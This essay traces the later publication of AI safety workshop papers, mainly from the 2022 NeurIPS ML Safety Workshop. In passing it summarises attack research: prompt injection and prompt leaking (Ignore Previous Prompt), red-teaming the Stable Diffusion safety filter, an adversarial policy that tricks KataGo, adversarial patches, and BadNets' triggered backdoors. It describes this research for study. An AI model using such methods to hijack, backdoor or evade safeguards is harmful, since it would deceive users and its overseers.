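None of these rates is for safety workshops, and it would be a mistake to average them or pick the one that seems closest. Lin and colleagues included papers that were already in print when they were posted on arXiv, and a workshop count should exclude such papers. They also covered all of computer science, where nearly half of the published preprints had gone to journals. Cortes and Lawrence followed full submissions to a main track, whereas many workshop papers are early drafts whose authors may never have planned a longer version. Tran and colleagues followed preprints that someone had thought worth citing to a government, and few workshop papers are cited that way.

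It is unclear whether a safety workshop's rate should be higher or lower than these. Its papers are often shorter and less finished than a typical preprint, but reviewers have already chosen them, and many come from groups that publish regularly at main conferences.

No direct study seems to exist for machine learning workshops on other subjects either, and the nearest thing is a small tally for the 2022 NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop. This is a little surprising. Lin and colleagues needed a language model to check 141,961 preprints, but one person could check 100 papers from one workshop by hand, reading the abstracts and writing to the authors when no published version turns up. If 40 of the 100 had been published, and they were a random sample of all safety workshop papers, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would be about 30% to 50%. Papers from a single workshop are not a random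 sample, so the real uncertainty would be greater.

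## What became of papers from the 2022 NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop

Papers from the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop of 9 December 2022 have had four years to be published at a conference or in a journal, enough time for several rounds of submission. Of sixteen papers that drew attention at the time, at least five were published. The workshop could have affected the decision to submit for only two of these five, because one conference had accepted one of them before the workshop and another was already reviewing two more.

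### The workshop and its prizes

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, lists the workshop as a past project on its page *CAIS Field Building*. The organisers asked for work on robustness (making systems withstand attackers and unusual situations), monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment, and "systemic safety" (their term for using machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks).

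The workshop's organizers believed its explicit discussion of existential risk, the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, was new. Much of the programme was more conventional, so the papers did not start with equal chances of later publication. A study of attacks on image classifiers could have been submitted to almost any machine learning conference, but fewer venues were suitable for an essay on aligning AI with individuals, companies and countries at once.

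Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, who chaired the 2022 NeurIPS workshops, accepted 63 of 106 proposals (59%), compared with an acceptance rate of 22% in 2026. The ML Safety Workshop was one of 15 that met online on 9 December, while the other 48 met in person on 2 and 3 December. Online meetings offer fewer of the chance conversations that might turn a short paper into a longer one.

The workshop was unusual for its prize money. Its organisers offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that discussed how the work related to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI, according to their ML Safety Newsletter. *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous* (Hodgeson, 2023), written by an employee of a winning team's company, reports that the workshop accepted over one hundred papers and gave ten best-paper awards. That makes an average of $5,000 per best paper. Open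 Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, may have covered part of the cost. It recommended a grant to the Center for AI Safety that went mainly to a fellowship for philosophers but also supported prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023).

The prizes probably made the workshop a poor sample of early-stage work. A team with a finished paper already on its way to a main conference could also submit it to the workshop with little extra effort and perhaps win $5,000.

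The existential-risk awards had a different aim. CAIS gave them to researchers who added a risk analysis in an appendix, hoping that writing it would lead some of them to do more relevant research later. The researchers could easily leave the appendix out of a conference version.

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), an evaluation for CAIS, estimates the workshop's benefit in "quality-adjusted research years". One such year is a full year's work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks). The evaluation estimates that the workshop, with a budget of $110,000, produced 360 of these years. With $75,000 less in prizes, it would still have produced 250, so that prize money added only 110. The evaluators describe most of their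 inputs as first-pass guesses, so these figures are best treated as a record of what CAIS expected.

The model does not include later publication. It assumes that people who submitted papers or attended would shift their research very slightly towards safety for many years, and nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from that shift. A workshop could therefore succeed by this standard even if none of its papers were later published elsewhere. The evaluators acknowledge that practitioners' impressions were not a robust basis for estimating the shift, and recommend that future assessments compare participants' research records before and after the event with those of a control group. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for this workshop.

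### Sixteen papers and where they went

The sixteen papers in this tally are the fifteen that a weekly AI safety newsletter summarised on the day of the workshop and one confirmed winner of a best-paper award. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), the confirmed winner, is about attacks that override a language model's instructions. The other nine winners are harder to identify. Hodgeson mentions that Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, worked on one of them. Russell co-authored the workshop's paper on attacking Go programs, so it may also have won, but it is not in the tally.

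ICLR published two of the sixteen under their original titles. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how a small language model identifies which person a sentence refers to. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* proposed a formula for predicting how performance changes as a model gets larger or trains on more data.

Two other papers changed their titles. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate's workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, argued that some goals for an agent, such as always being able to return to its starting state, cannot be expressed as maximising a single numerical reward. They later published the work at UAI, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, with a much more cautious title that shares only the word "the" with the original.

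The other renamed paper concerned feature visualisation, a technique that generates the image that some part of a neural network responds to most strongly. The paper showed that someone could alter a network so that these images misled people inspecting it. The project appears to have grown into a paper at AAAI 2024.

The remaining published paper is about detecting unreliable predictions. Many researchers try to detect inputs unlike the training data, but a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones. The paper proposed detecting the inputs that the model gets wrong instead. It appeared at AAAI in February 2023, but AAAI had announced its decisions in November 2022, before the workshop took place.

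| Workshop paper | Later peer-reviewed publication identified by December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *Interpretability in the Wild* | ICLR, same title | May 2023 |
| *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* | ICLR, same title | May 2023 |
| *The Reward Hypothesis is False* | UAI, as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* | August 2023 |
| Attacks on feature visualisation | AAAI, as *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* | February 2024 |
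| Detecting inputs that a model gets wrong | AAAI, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* | February 2023 (accepted before the workshop) |
| *Ignore Previous Prompt* | None; workshop only | |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | None identified | |
| Human recognition times and attacks on image models | None identified | |
| Detecting attacks from the way an input passes through a model | None identified | |
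| Attacks on language models that detect malware | None identified | |
| Aligning systems whose goals change | None identified | |
| Robustness of inverse reinforcement learning | None identified | |
| Types of out-of-distribution input | None identified | |
| Alignment for individuals, organisations and countries | None identified | |
| Safety constraints in reinforcement learning | None identified | |
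| Whether debate helps people answer questions | None identified | |

*Ignore Previous Prompt* was probably not published at a main conference or in a journal after the workshop. Its arXiv page has a single version, from November 2022, with a comment that lists only this workshop. The company's own page for the paper lists the workshop award but no later venue.

It is less certain whether *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, by Rando, Paleka and colleagues, was later published. They reverse-engineered the image generator's filter, which compared each generated image with 17 unsafe concepts and blacked out any that was too similar to one. They found that it aimed to block sexual content but ignored violence. They had posted five versions on arXiv by 10 November 2022, a month before the workshop, so they were still revising the text, but no conference version has been found. For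 the nine papers below it in the table, the tally relies on public records, without letters to the authors or a check of each author's publication list, so some may well have been published under titles that changed as much as Skalse and Abate's did.

The paper that AAAI had already accepted must be excluded, which leaves fifteen. Four were later published, one was not, and ten are unresolved. The publication rate for this group is therefore between 4/15 (27%) and 14/15 (93%), depending on how many of the unresolved papers were published. A more thorough search would narrow that range but would not give a rate for the whole workshop, because these papers are not a random sample of the hundred or more on the programme. The newsletter's editors picked papers they found interesting, including one by a colleague, and the workshop's judges picked the award winner.

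Two more papers from the workshop show how easily selection can change the result. The Go paper went on to ICML 2023. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn et al., 2022), which proposed measuring how sure a language model is of an answer by treating differently worded answers with the same meaning as the same, was published at ICLR 2023 under the same title. Adding both would raise the minimum rate from 27% to 35% (6/17). But they come to mind because they became well known, and an obscure workshop paper with no later version would be much less likely to be added.

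A third paper outside the set is difficult to classify. Raj and colleagues (2022) presented *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* at the workshop, and its arXiv page still names the workshop. In August 2023 the same three researchers and a fourth posted a separate preprint on the subject, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, which they revised in April 2025. The two titles share seven of their eleven distinct words, a score of 0.64. That would pass the 0.55 threshold that Barbieri and colleagues used for security papers, even though the researchers evidently regarded the preprints as two works. If a journal published the second preprint, one person might count it as a later version of the workshop paper and another as a sequel.

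*Interpretability in the Wild* and *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* were already under review at ICLR when the workshop met. The workshop could have influenced the decision to submit to the publishing conference for only two papers in the set, the UAI paper and the AAAI 2024 paper, because only those conferences had submission deadlines after the workshop. Both papers could have gone to those conferences without it.

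### *Interpretability in the Wild* was already at ICLR

"Interpretability in the Wild: a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small", by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, was presented at the workshop and later published at ICLR 2023, a main machine learning conference. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible, which are components that move information from one part of a text to another.

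The mechanism they found works roughly by elimination. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Other heads use this to turn attention away from "John", and a third group, the "name movers", copies the remaining name. If the researchers switch the name movers off, backup heads take over the copying, which was a surprise and made the mechanism harder to identify.

They then tested the explanation on three criteria. It is faithful if the identified heads can do the task about as well as the whole model, complete if it includes all the heads that the model uses, and minimal if it includes no unnecessary ones. The results supported the explanation but revealed gaps in it.

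The workshop and ICLR papers have the same title and five authors. The abstracts in the two records are identical apart from punctuation, and both give 28 attention heads in seven classes. Comparing only these records would suggest that the paper had not changed.

The arXiv version of 1 November 2022, however, gives 26 heads and no longer describes the task as one that "requires logical reasoning". Its abstract mentions only causal interventions as methods, whereas the workshop abstract also mentions projections. An intervention changes what a component does and measures the effect on the model's answer. A projection translates a component's output into the words it seems to make more likely, which can suggest what the component does without showing that the model relies on it. The revised abstract therefore makes a smaller claim about the task and bases the explanation on stronger evidence.

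The authors probably entered the older abstract in both submission forms in September, and the ICLR website still shows it. The abstract on a conference web page can therefore be older than the preprint, even when the conference took place six months after the preprint appeared.

The calendar for that autumn shows how little time the workshop had to affect either this paper or the one on Go.

| Date | Event |
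|---|---|
| 28 September 2022 | ICLR 2023 paper deadline |
| 30 September | ML Safety Workshop paper deadline |
| 20 October | Last day for NeurIPS workshops to send decisions |
| 1 November | *Interpretability in the Wild* and the Go paper appear on arXiv |
| Early November | ICLR releases its reviews |
| 9 December | ML Safety Workshop |
| 9 January 2023 | Second arXiv version of the Go paper |
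| 20 January | ICLR decisions |
| 26 January | ICML 2023 paper deadline |
| 24 April | ICML decisions |

*Interpretability in the Wild* had to be submitted to ICLR two days before the workshop deadline, so the workshop cannot have been the reason for writing a full paper or trying a main conference. The paper's ICLR reviews had also arrived about a month before the workshop met.

The workshop's reviews could have had a small influence on *Interpretability in the Wild*. The authors should have heard from the workshop by 20 October, at least twelve days before they posted the version with 26 heads, and they had not yet seen the ICLR reviews. If any referee prompted the changes in that version, it was one from the workshop. But a team that had just submitted an ambitious paper would probably have kept checking it anyway, and the changes to the number of heads and the description of the methods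 look more like the result of that checking than a response to a light workshop review. Comments made on 9 December could have affected only the final version, after ICLR accepted the paper. The workshop gave the paper an additional audience while ICLR was deciding whether to accept it. The same dates apply to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* and *Semantic Uncertainty*.

### The Go paper changed its attack and its title

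The paper on Go changed far more after the workshop. Its subject was KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. Researchers had already shown that small, deliberate changes to an image can fool a classifier, and the team wanted to know whether a program that plays better than any human has comparable weaknesses. They trained an opposing program, called an adversarial policy, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary only had to find positions that this copy handled badly, so it did not need to become good at Go in general.

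*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), presented at the ML Safety Workshop, describes an adversary that beat the Go program KataGo in more than 99% of games when KataGo played without searching through possible continuations. The adversary won more than 50% of games when KataGo searched enough to be nearly superhuman. Human amateurs could easily beat the adversary, so it was not winning by playing Go better than KataGo.

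The adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and they then count their territory. KataGo would pass when it seemed to be far ahead, with a few of the adversary's stones stranded inside its territory. Human players would normally treat such stones as dead and remove them, but the experiment's rules left them on the board, so KataGo lost the territory around them. Soon after the preprint appeared, Go players objected that the attack exploited a scoring technicality. The result still had some meaning because KataGo had been trained under rules of this kind, but the objection weakened the claim that the program had a serious flaw in its understanding of the game.

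The later paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, largely answered the objection. According to the abstract on co-author Adam Gleave's website, the adversary wins by tricking KataGo into serious blunders. In the best-known version of the attack, the adversary lets KataGo surround a group of the adversary's stones, then captures the surrounding ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. KataGo loses so many stones this way that it would lose the game under any scoring rule.

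| | ML Safety Workshop | Deep RL workshop | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength claimed in the title | Professional-level | Professional-level | Superhuman |
| Wins when KataGo does not search | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Wins when KataGo searches | Over 50% (near-superhuman) | Over 80% (near-superhuman) | Over 97% (superhuman) |
| How the adversary wins | KataGo ends the game early | KataGo ends the game early | KataGo blunders |
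| Tested on other Go programs | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract | Yes, and it works without retraining |

The middle column comes from a paper with the same title that the team presented at a second workshop, on deep reinforcement learning, at the same conference. The increase from 50% to 80% suggests that the team was still improving the attack while preparing its workshop papers.

The later abstract adds two results to those in the workshop abstracts. The attack works against other superhuman Go programs that the adversary never trained against, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo. Human experts can also understand the strategy well enough to use it. The team reports that training its adversaries took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, which is modest for beating a superhuman program but still a large amount of computation.

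The arXiv history of the Go paper helps to date these changes. The team posted the first version on 1 November 2022 and the second on 9 January 2023, 31 days after the workshop and 17 days before the ICML deadline. The second version already has the new title and eleven authors, two more than the workshop paper. Its file is also about seven times as large (6,054 KB compared with 838 KB). File size is a crude measure because pictures of Go boards take up much more space than text, but together with the new title and additional authors, the increase suggests a substantial rewrite. Further versions followed in February and July.

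The paper could not have been under review at ICML when the workshop met, because ICML's submission deadline was still seven weeks away. An earlier submission elsewhere is harder to rule out. The ICLR deadline was two days before the workshop's, and a rejection from ICLR, or critical reviews in November, could have led to the same rewrite.

Unlike *Interpretability in the Wild*, the Go paper changed between the workshop and its submission to the conference that published it, so the workshop could have influenced the published version. For example, someone watching the presentation on 9 December might have asked whether the attack would still work under different scoring rules or against another program.

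The workshop probably did not shape the revised paper much. A month is a short time to devise a new attack, train it with a sizeable fraction of KataGo's original computing power, test it on other programs and rewrite the paper, so the team had very likely begun this work before the workshop met. Criticism from Go players was a more obvious reason to begin. The preprint had been public since 1 November, and players had been pointing out the problem with the scoring rules for weeks before the presentation.

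ICML's reviewers may also have affected the paper. The version the team posted on 13 July 2023, after ICML had accepted the paper, includes tests showing that the weakness persisted in copies of KataGo trained to resist the attack.

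## Papers that stayed at workshops, on arXiv or on forums

*Ignore Previous Prompt* won a best-paper award at the 2022 ML Safety Workshop but never reached a main track. Two older papers about fooling image classifiers in the physical world have no main-track version either, and researchers were still citing all three in 2026. These papers are unusual, since most that go no further than a workshop probably have few readers, but they are documented well enough to show some of the reasons a paper doesn't reach a main track.

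### Three papers with no main-track version

The oldest of the three began as a main-track submission. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) showed that pictures altered to mislead a classifier often still misled it after being printed and photographed with a phone. The paper first appeared on arXiv on 8 July 2016. A third version followed on 4 November, the deadline for ICLR's 2017 main track, and one copy of the paper has the header "Under review as a conference paper at ICLR 2017". The final arXiv version, from 11 February 2017, has the header "Workshop track - ICLR 2017".

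The ICLR 2017 workshop track took three-page abstracts on any subject within the conference's scope, so it was not a safety workshop. According to the 2017 call for ICLR's *Workshop Track*, some papers rejected from the main track might also be invited. ICLR accepted 198 of the 490 main-track submissions, moved 47 to the workshop track and rejected 245, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2017 Venue Overview*. Kurakin and colleagues' paper was probably one of the 47. DBLP's *5th ICLR 2017* (2017) lists it under "Workshop Track Proceedings", a confusing name because ICLR allowed workshop-track papers to be published elsewhere.

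The paper later appeared only as a chapter in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, a collection Roman Yampolskiy edited in 2018. Anyone who counts only conferences and journals would class it as unpublished, but Lin and colleagues, who counted books in their study of preprints, would have classed it as published.

Kurakin and colleagues' paper was credited as early work without appearing in a main conference track. During ICLR's review, they pointed out that the most similar paper had become public after theirs, although it had been submitted to a conference first. Ten years later, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) traces the beginning of its field to them. The security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper also included the paper in *Three Paper Thursday*, a short reading list on attacking vision systems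 in real life.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, described a printed sticker that makes a classifier ignore the rest of a scene and report an object of the attacker's choice. They argued that security researchers had concentrated too much on changes that people cannot see. Someone trying to get an object past an airport camera may not care whether a human would notice the sticker. The team presented the paper at a workshop on machine learning and computer security at NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS). Google's page for the paper gives a NIPS workshop as the venue, and DBLP lists it only as an arXiv preprint. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) calls *Adversarial Patch* "a key foundation" for later research on physical patches.

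Ilyas, Athalye and colleagues (2017) gave a talk and demonstration at the same workshop on *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, a closely related paper from which Brown and colleagues had adapted a technique. Athalye and colleagues presented it as a talk in the ICML main track in 2018. Main-track reviewers were evidently willing to accept work on the subject, so the subject alone can't explain why *Adversarial Patch* stayed at the workshop.

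*Ignore Previous Prompt* has the shortest publication history, with one arXiv version, one workshop appearance and no main-track version. In it, Perez and Ribeiro studied goal hijacking, which diverts a language model from its task to the attacker's, and prompt leaking, which gets the model to reveal its hidden instructions. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) cites it as a workshop paper, and *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) cites it as an arXiv preprint.

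### Why a paper stops

Rejection probably explains why Kurakin and colleagues' paper was in the workshop track, but why it stayed there is unknown. The three researchers could have tried another conference, and they were capable of getting into one. ML Anthology, a database of machine learning papers, lists their *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* among the ICLR 2017 papers, and DBLP's list for the workshop track does not include it, so it must have been in the main track. They may have felt that one main-track paper on the subject was enough, or they may have tried elsewhere and been rejected again.

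*Ignore Previous Prompt* may have quickly become outdated. Perez and Ribeiro tested GPT-3, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after their preprint appeared and nine days before the workshop. A main-track reviewer in 2023 would very likely have asked for results on ChatGPT. The basic idea was also already public. Simon Willison's blog post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) came out on 12 September 2022, more than two weeks before the workshop's deadline, and quoted an example that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. The 2023 benchmark cites both Willison's post and the workshop paper. ChatGPT's release stopped one of Jagielski's workshop papers, but there is no evidence that it stopped this one.

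The two researchers may also have had little to gain from a main-track paper. Their employer, AE Studio, builds software for clients, and a company like that doesn't promote people for such papers in the way a university might. Hodgeson wrote on the company's blog that "We're not here just to write papers and win awards", and the post ends by inviting readers to become clients. The workshop award had already given AE Studio something to advertise, and a main-track acceptance many months later would have added little. This is evidence about the company's interests, though, and the researchers' own interests may have been different.

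Some papers stay at workshops because their authors consider them finished. *Adversarial Patch* seems the most likely example of the three. The workshop's 2017 *Call for Papers* allowed four pages for new research, and Brown and colleagues used them to compare several versions of the patch, including a disguised one, and to test a printed copy. Their conclusion does not promise further experiments. This is weak evidence, because a paper that several conferences had rejected could look the same. Most conferences did not publish rejected submissions at the time, so only the team knows whether it submitted the paper elsewhere.

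### Research written for a forum

Other work is never submitted to a conference because its authors most want to reach people on a forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. They acknowledge that safety research often appears first on arXiv, and that their review leaves out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which they call central platforms for some communities. An author can post an argument on these forums the day it is finished and get replies from specialists within hours. A forum post suits a conceptual essay with no experiments, on a subject that main tracks seldom cover, much better than a nine-page conference paper does.

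The best figures on how common this is come from MATS, which trains people to do AI safety research under experienced mentors. In early to mid 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who answered, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common form was a post on the forum LessWrong, at 45%.

Only 46% of alumni answered, so the true figure could be anywhere from 31% (0.68 × 0.46), if none of the others had published anything, to 85%, if all of them had. It is probably lower than 68%, because people with results to report tend to be more willing to answer a survey. MATS describes the sample in a newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents, as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

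MATS also keeps a record of its fellows' papers that does not depend on survey responses. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (MATS, 2026) gives the number of fellows in each round with at least one publication. MATS separately lists fellows who stay for an extension after the main programme.

| MATS round | Main programme only | Stayed for the extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
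| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | |

The figure for round 9 is low mostly because those fellows had had only about six months to publish. Across rounds 5 to 8, 203 of 295 fellows (69%) had a publication. The share in the 2024 survey was almost the same, at 68%, but that survey counted forum posts and the newer record counts papers. MATS fellows may therefore have moved from forums towards papers, though the two groups and methods differ too much to be sure.

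Fellows who stayed for the extension published more often in every round. The extra months surely helped, because many fellows finish the ten-week main programme with a promising project but no results solid enough to publish. But MATS also selected which fellows could stay. For the first of these extensions, in 2024, it required an endorsement from the fellow's mentor, independent funding and a good research plan, and accepted 72% of applicants.

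It is also hard to tell from MATS's account of that extension where the papers were published. MATS reports that about 75% of the fellows published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. It describes 57% in one place as the share of those publications that a conference accepted, and in another as the share of the whole cohort with a peer-reviewed paper. The first reading would mean 43% of the cohort and the second 57%, and the surveys behind these figures had only 16 and 18 respondents. Neither reading separates main-track papers from workshop papers. MATS lists the deadlines for NeurIPS (22 May) and the ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability (a week later) as important milestones, so the fellows were aiming at both.

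Work posted on a forum may also be forgotten. One respondent to the 2024 survey had about ten project ideas and wanted to start with those that connected to other people's work. This person saw the alternative as writing something up, getting some upvotes on LessWrong and seeing it slip "into oblivion".

### When a workshop paper is enough

A workshop paper can help someone enter the field even if it never becomes a conference paper. Another respondent to the 2024 MATS survey reported that the skills and workshop paper from the programme "led directly to me getting a job in AI alignment". An employer who doesn't know an applicant can read the paper and ask about it in an interview. MATS calls this legible career capital, and 38% of alumni who described how the programme had helped them in hiring mentioned it.

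Workshops also decide sooner, which matters to students applying for doctorates. Many American doctoral programmes close their applications in December. NeurIPS workshops decide by the end of September, early enough for a student to list the paper, while ICLR's mid-December decision comes too late for many applications. A main-track paper would be the stronger credential, but an admissions committee learns little from a paper listed as "under review".

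Training programmes also look at earlier papers, and places on them are scarce. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its tenth round, in the summer of 2026, and made about 120 offers. It analysed rounds 8 and 9 and found that a score for the applicant's publication record was the strongest single predictor of whether a fellow went on to publish, and it recommended keeping a similar score for the next round. A first workshop paper may therefore help its author get into a programme where they can write a better one.

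Publishing a paper does not guarantee a job, however. Most of the 2024 MATS extension fellows produced some kind of publication, yet 3 of the 18 who answered the follow-up survey had no job or other funded position five months later. Many had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. The fellows' most common worries included their technical readiness and whether they had enough research experience to be credible.

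The lack of a later version can be a sign that the author's career went well. If a workshop paper leads to a job, the author may have less reason to return to it, because the new employer has its own projects and expanding the paper for a main track could take months.

### What "accepted at NeurIPS" can mean

Because a workshop paper is valuable as a credential, people have a reason to describe it as something more prestigious. Algoverse (2025), a programme that guides students through research projects, announced on 27 October 2025 that 60 papers by 230 of its students had been "accepted to NeurIPS 2025". It described NeurIPS as the most prestigious conference in AI and publications there as "groundbreaking contributions".

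The list below the announcement shows that these were workshop papers. Algoverse grouped them by workshop, including Mechanistic Interpretability, Reliable ML and LockLLM, and marked none as a main-track paper. Algoverse was still adding to the list, which had 54 different titles, nine of them under two workshops. The word "workshop" occurs only once in the post, in the name of one of the groups.

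A machine learning researcher would probably understand this from the headings. A parent or an admissions officer in another field might not, and would reasonably assume that the papers had passed the main track's much stricter review. Students who write "workshop paper" on their applications then look less impressive than students with the same achievement who write "NeurIPS".

Algoverse also said the previous year's authors had gone on to Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and other leading universities. The post advertised the programme's next intake and did not compare these students with similar ones who had no paper. Teenagers and undergraduates who do research in their spare time often get into good universities even without a paper.

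Programmes that recruit students are not the only ones to blur the distinction between a workshop and its main conference. Hodgeson's post opens with an award at "a highfalutin' ML conference (NeurIPS 2022)" and names the workshop a little further down, while AE Studio's research page for *Ignore Previous Prompt* names it straight away. Sometimes the workshop is left out with no intent to impress. The copy of *Adversarial Patch* on the workshop's website has a standard footer that names the 31st Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems but not the workshop. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) cites the paper as "in NIPS, 2017". Someone tracing later publications who relied on that citation would wrongly record it as a main-track paper. ML Anthology could cause the same mistake, because it lists workshop-track and main-track papers from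 ICLR 2017 together.

Defenders of workshops reasonably argue that it is unfair to judge them as a lesser kind of main track, because they exist so that people can get comments on unfinished work and meet others who care about the same problem. The 2017 security workshop had an "encore" track for papers that were already in print. Those authors gained no new publication by coming, so they presumably wanted the audience. ICLR said its 2017 workshop track would favour late-breaking developments, very novel ideas and position papers, which main-track reviewers might consider premature.

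The reply is a good defense of Algoverse's students, who did what workshops invite people to do, but it doesn't excuse an announcement that relied on the main track's reputation. The announcement could have named the workshops in its first paragraph with a few more words.

New researchers seem to want the contacts that workshops offer. In the 2024 MATS survey, 46% of alumni said they would benefit from more connections to possible collaborators, compared with 39% who wanted job recommendations. 63% had already met someone to do research with through MATS. Nobody seems to have asked presenters at safety workshops the same question, but a student who spends two hours presenting a poster has a decent chance of meeting someone useful, whatever later happens to the paper.

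## Journals and position-paper tracks as later destinations

A paper on neural networks with hidden backdoors, presented at the same 2017 NIPS security workshop as *Adversarial Patch*, was later published in a journal. Safety researchers can use journals and the newer conference tracks for position papers to publish work that a main track would reject or that they never intended for one.

### *BadNets* from workshop to journal

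*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examines the risks of paying another company to train a neural network, or downloading one that a stranger has trained. The customer will normally accept the network if it is accurate enough on their private test data. A dishonest supplier can exploit this by building in a backdoor, so that the network behaves normally on ordinary inputs, including the test data, but gives an answer the supplier has chosen whenever an input contains a secret trigger.

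The journal version, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, appeared in IEEE Access in 2019. In one experiment, a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign triggered the network's backdoor. The network classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on unmarked images fell by less than 1%. Retraining the network for a new task did not remove the backdoor. When the researchers adapted a backdoored network from American to Swedish road signs, it did 25% worse on average on Swedish signs with the trigger.

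Siddharth Garg presented *BadNets* (2017) in a contributed talk at the workshop in December 2017, and it won the prize for the best paper on attacks, according to NYU's *Best attack paper award at NIPS ML'Sec17*. The journal version has a fourth author, Kang Liu, and its subtitle changed from "Identifying Vulnerabilities in the Machine Learning Model Supply Chain" to "Evaluating Backdooring Attacks on Deep Neural Networks". The two full titles share only one of their 17 distinct words, "BadNets", so the title-matching methods used for security preprints would have missed the connection.

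In a footnote, Gu and colleagues explain that the workshop paper was a four-page preliminary version and that the workshop had no formal proceedings. They say the journal article added full evaluations of the attacks on handwritten digits and traffic signs, a way to strengthen a backdoor so it does more damage after retraining, and a security check of a popular online library of trained models.

The four-page workshop paper may well have been cut down from the longer version that became a journal article. The preprint had been on arXiv since 22 August 2017, more than three months before the workshop, and its file was almost exactly as large (5,662 KB) as that of the revised version of March 2019 (5,682 KB). If the long version came first, the workshop gave the work an audience and a prize but had little to do with its length.

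### What TMLR asks of a paper

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is a journal designed for papers that researchers would otherwise send to a conference. It takes conference-length submissions all year, so an author who gets useful comments at a workshop in December can submit whenever the revision is ready.

Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, an action editor takes charge of each paper within a week and can reject it immediately if, for example, it is out of scope or poor. Otherwise the editor finds at least three reviewers, and the anonymized paper becomes public on OpenReview. Authors can respond to the reviews and upload revisions. Reviewers may give their final recommendations starting two weeks after all the reviews become public, and the editor then accepts the paper, asks for minor revisions or rejects it. Authors can revise and resubmit a rejected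 paper unless they have added their names to the public copy of the rejected version.

TMLR's standard for acceptance differs from a main conference track's even more than its timetable does. NeurIPS reviewers score a paper's significance and originality, while TMLR reviewers consider whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, a reviewer who is unsure whether readers would be interested should assume they would be, and nobody should reject a paper because its method is not novel enough or does not set a benchmark record.

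Authors whose claims go beyond their evidence can either run more experiments or narrow their claims. If *Ignore Previous Prompt* had limited its conclusions to GPT-3, a TMLR reviewer might have accepted it without results on ChatGPT, but might also have questioned whether readers were still interested in GPT-3.

Acceptance at TMLR means that reviewers found a paper sound, without necessarily finding it important. The journal gives certifications to papers its editors consider especially good, and it compares the highest to a best-paper award at a leading conference. Anyone calculating a later-publication rate for a safety workshop should report TMLR and main-track papers separately, because reviewers selected them for different qualities.

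TMLR accepts work that has appeared at a workshop if the workshop has publicly declared in writing that it is non-archival. Unlike many other journals, it does not accept expanded versions of conference papers. A NeurIPS workshop paper can therefore be submitted to TMLR without new material, but a paper in SafeAI's published proceedings is ineligible. According to its *Acceptance criteria*, DMLR, a journal about data in machine learning, accepts extended versions of both workshop and conference papers if at least 30% of the content is new.

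### From a journal back to a conference

An author who chooses a journal gives up the chance to publish the same paper at a main conference, but may still be able to present it at one. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML have a joint Journal-to-Conference Track for this. According to NeurIPS, authors can present certain recent papers from TMLR or the older Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) at one of the three conferences, usually as a poster.

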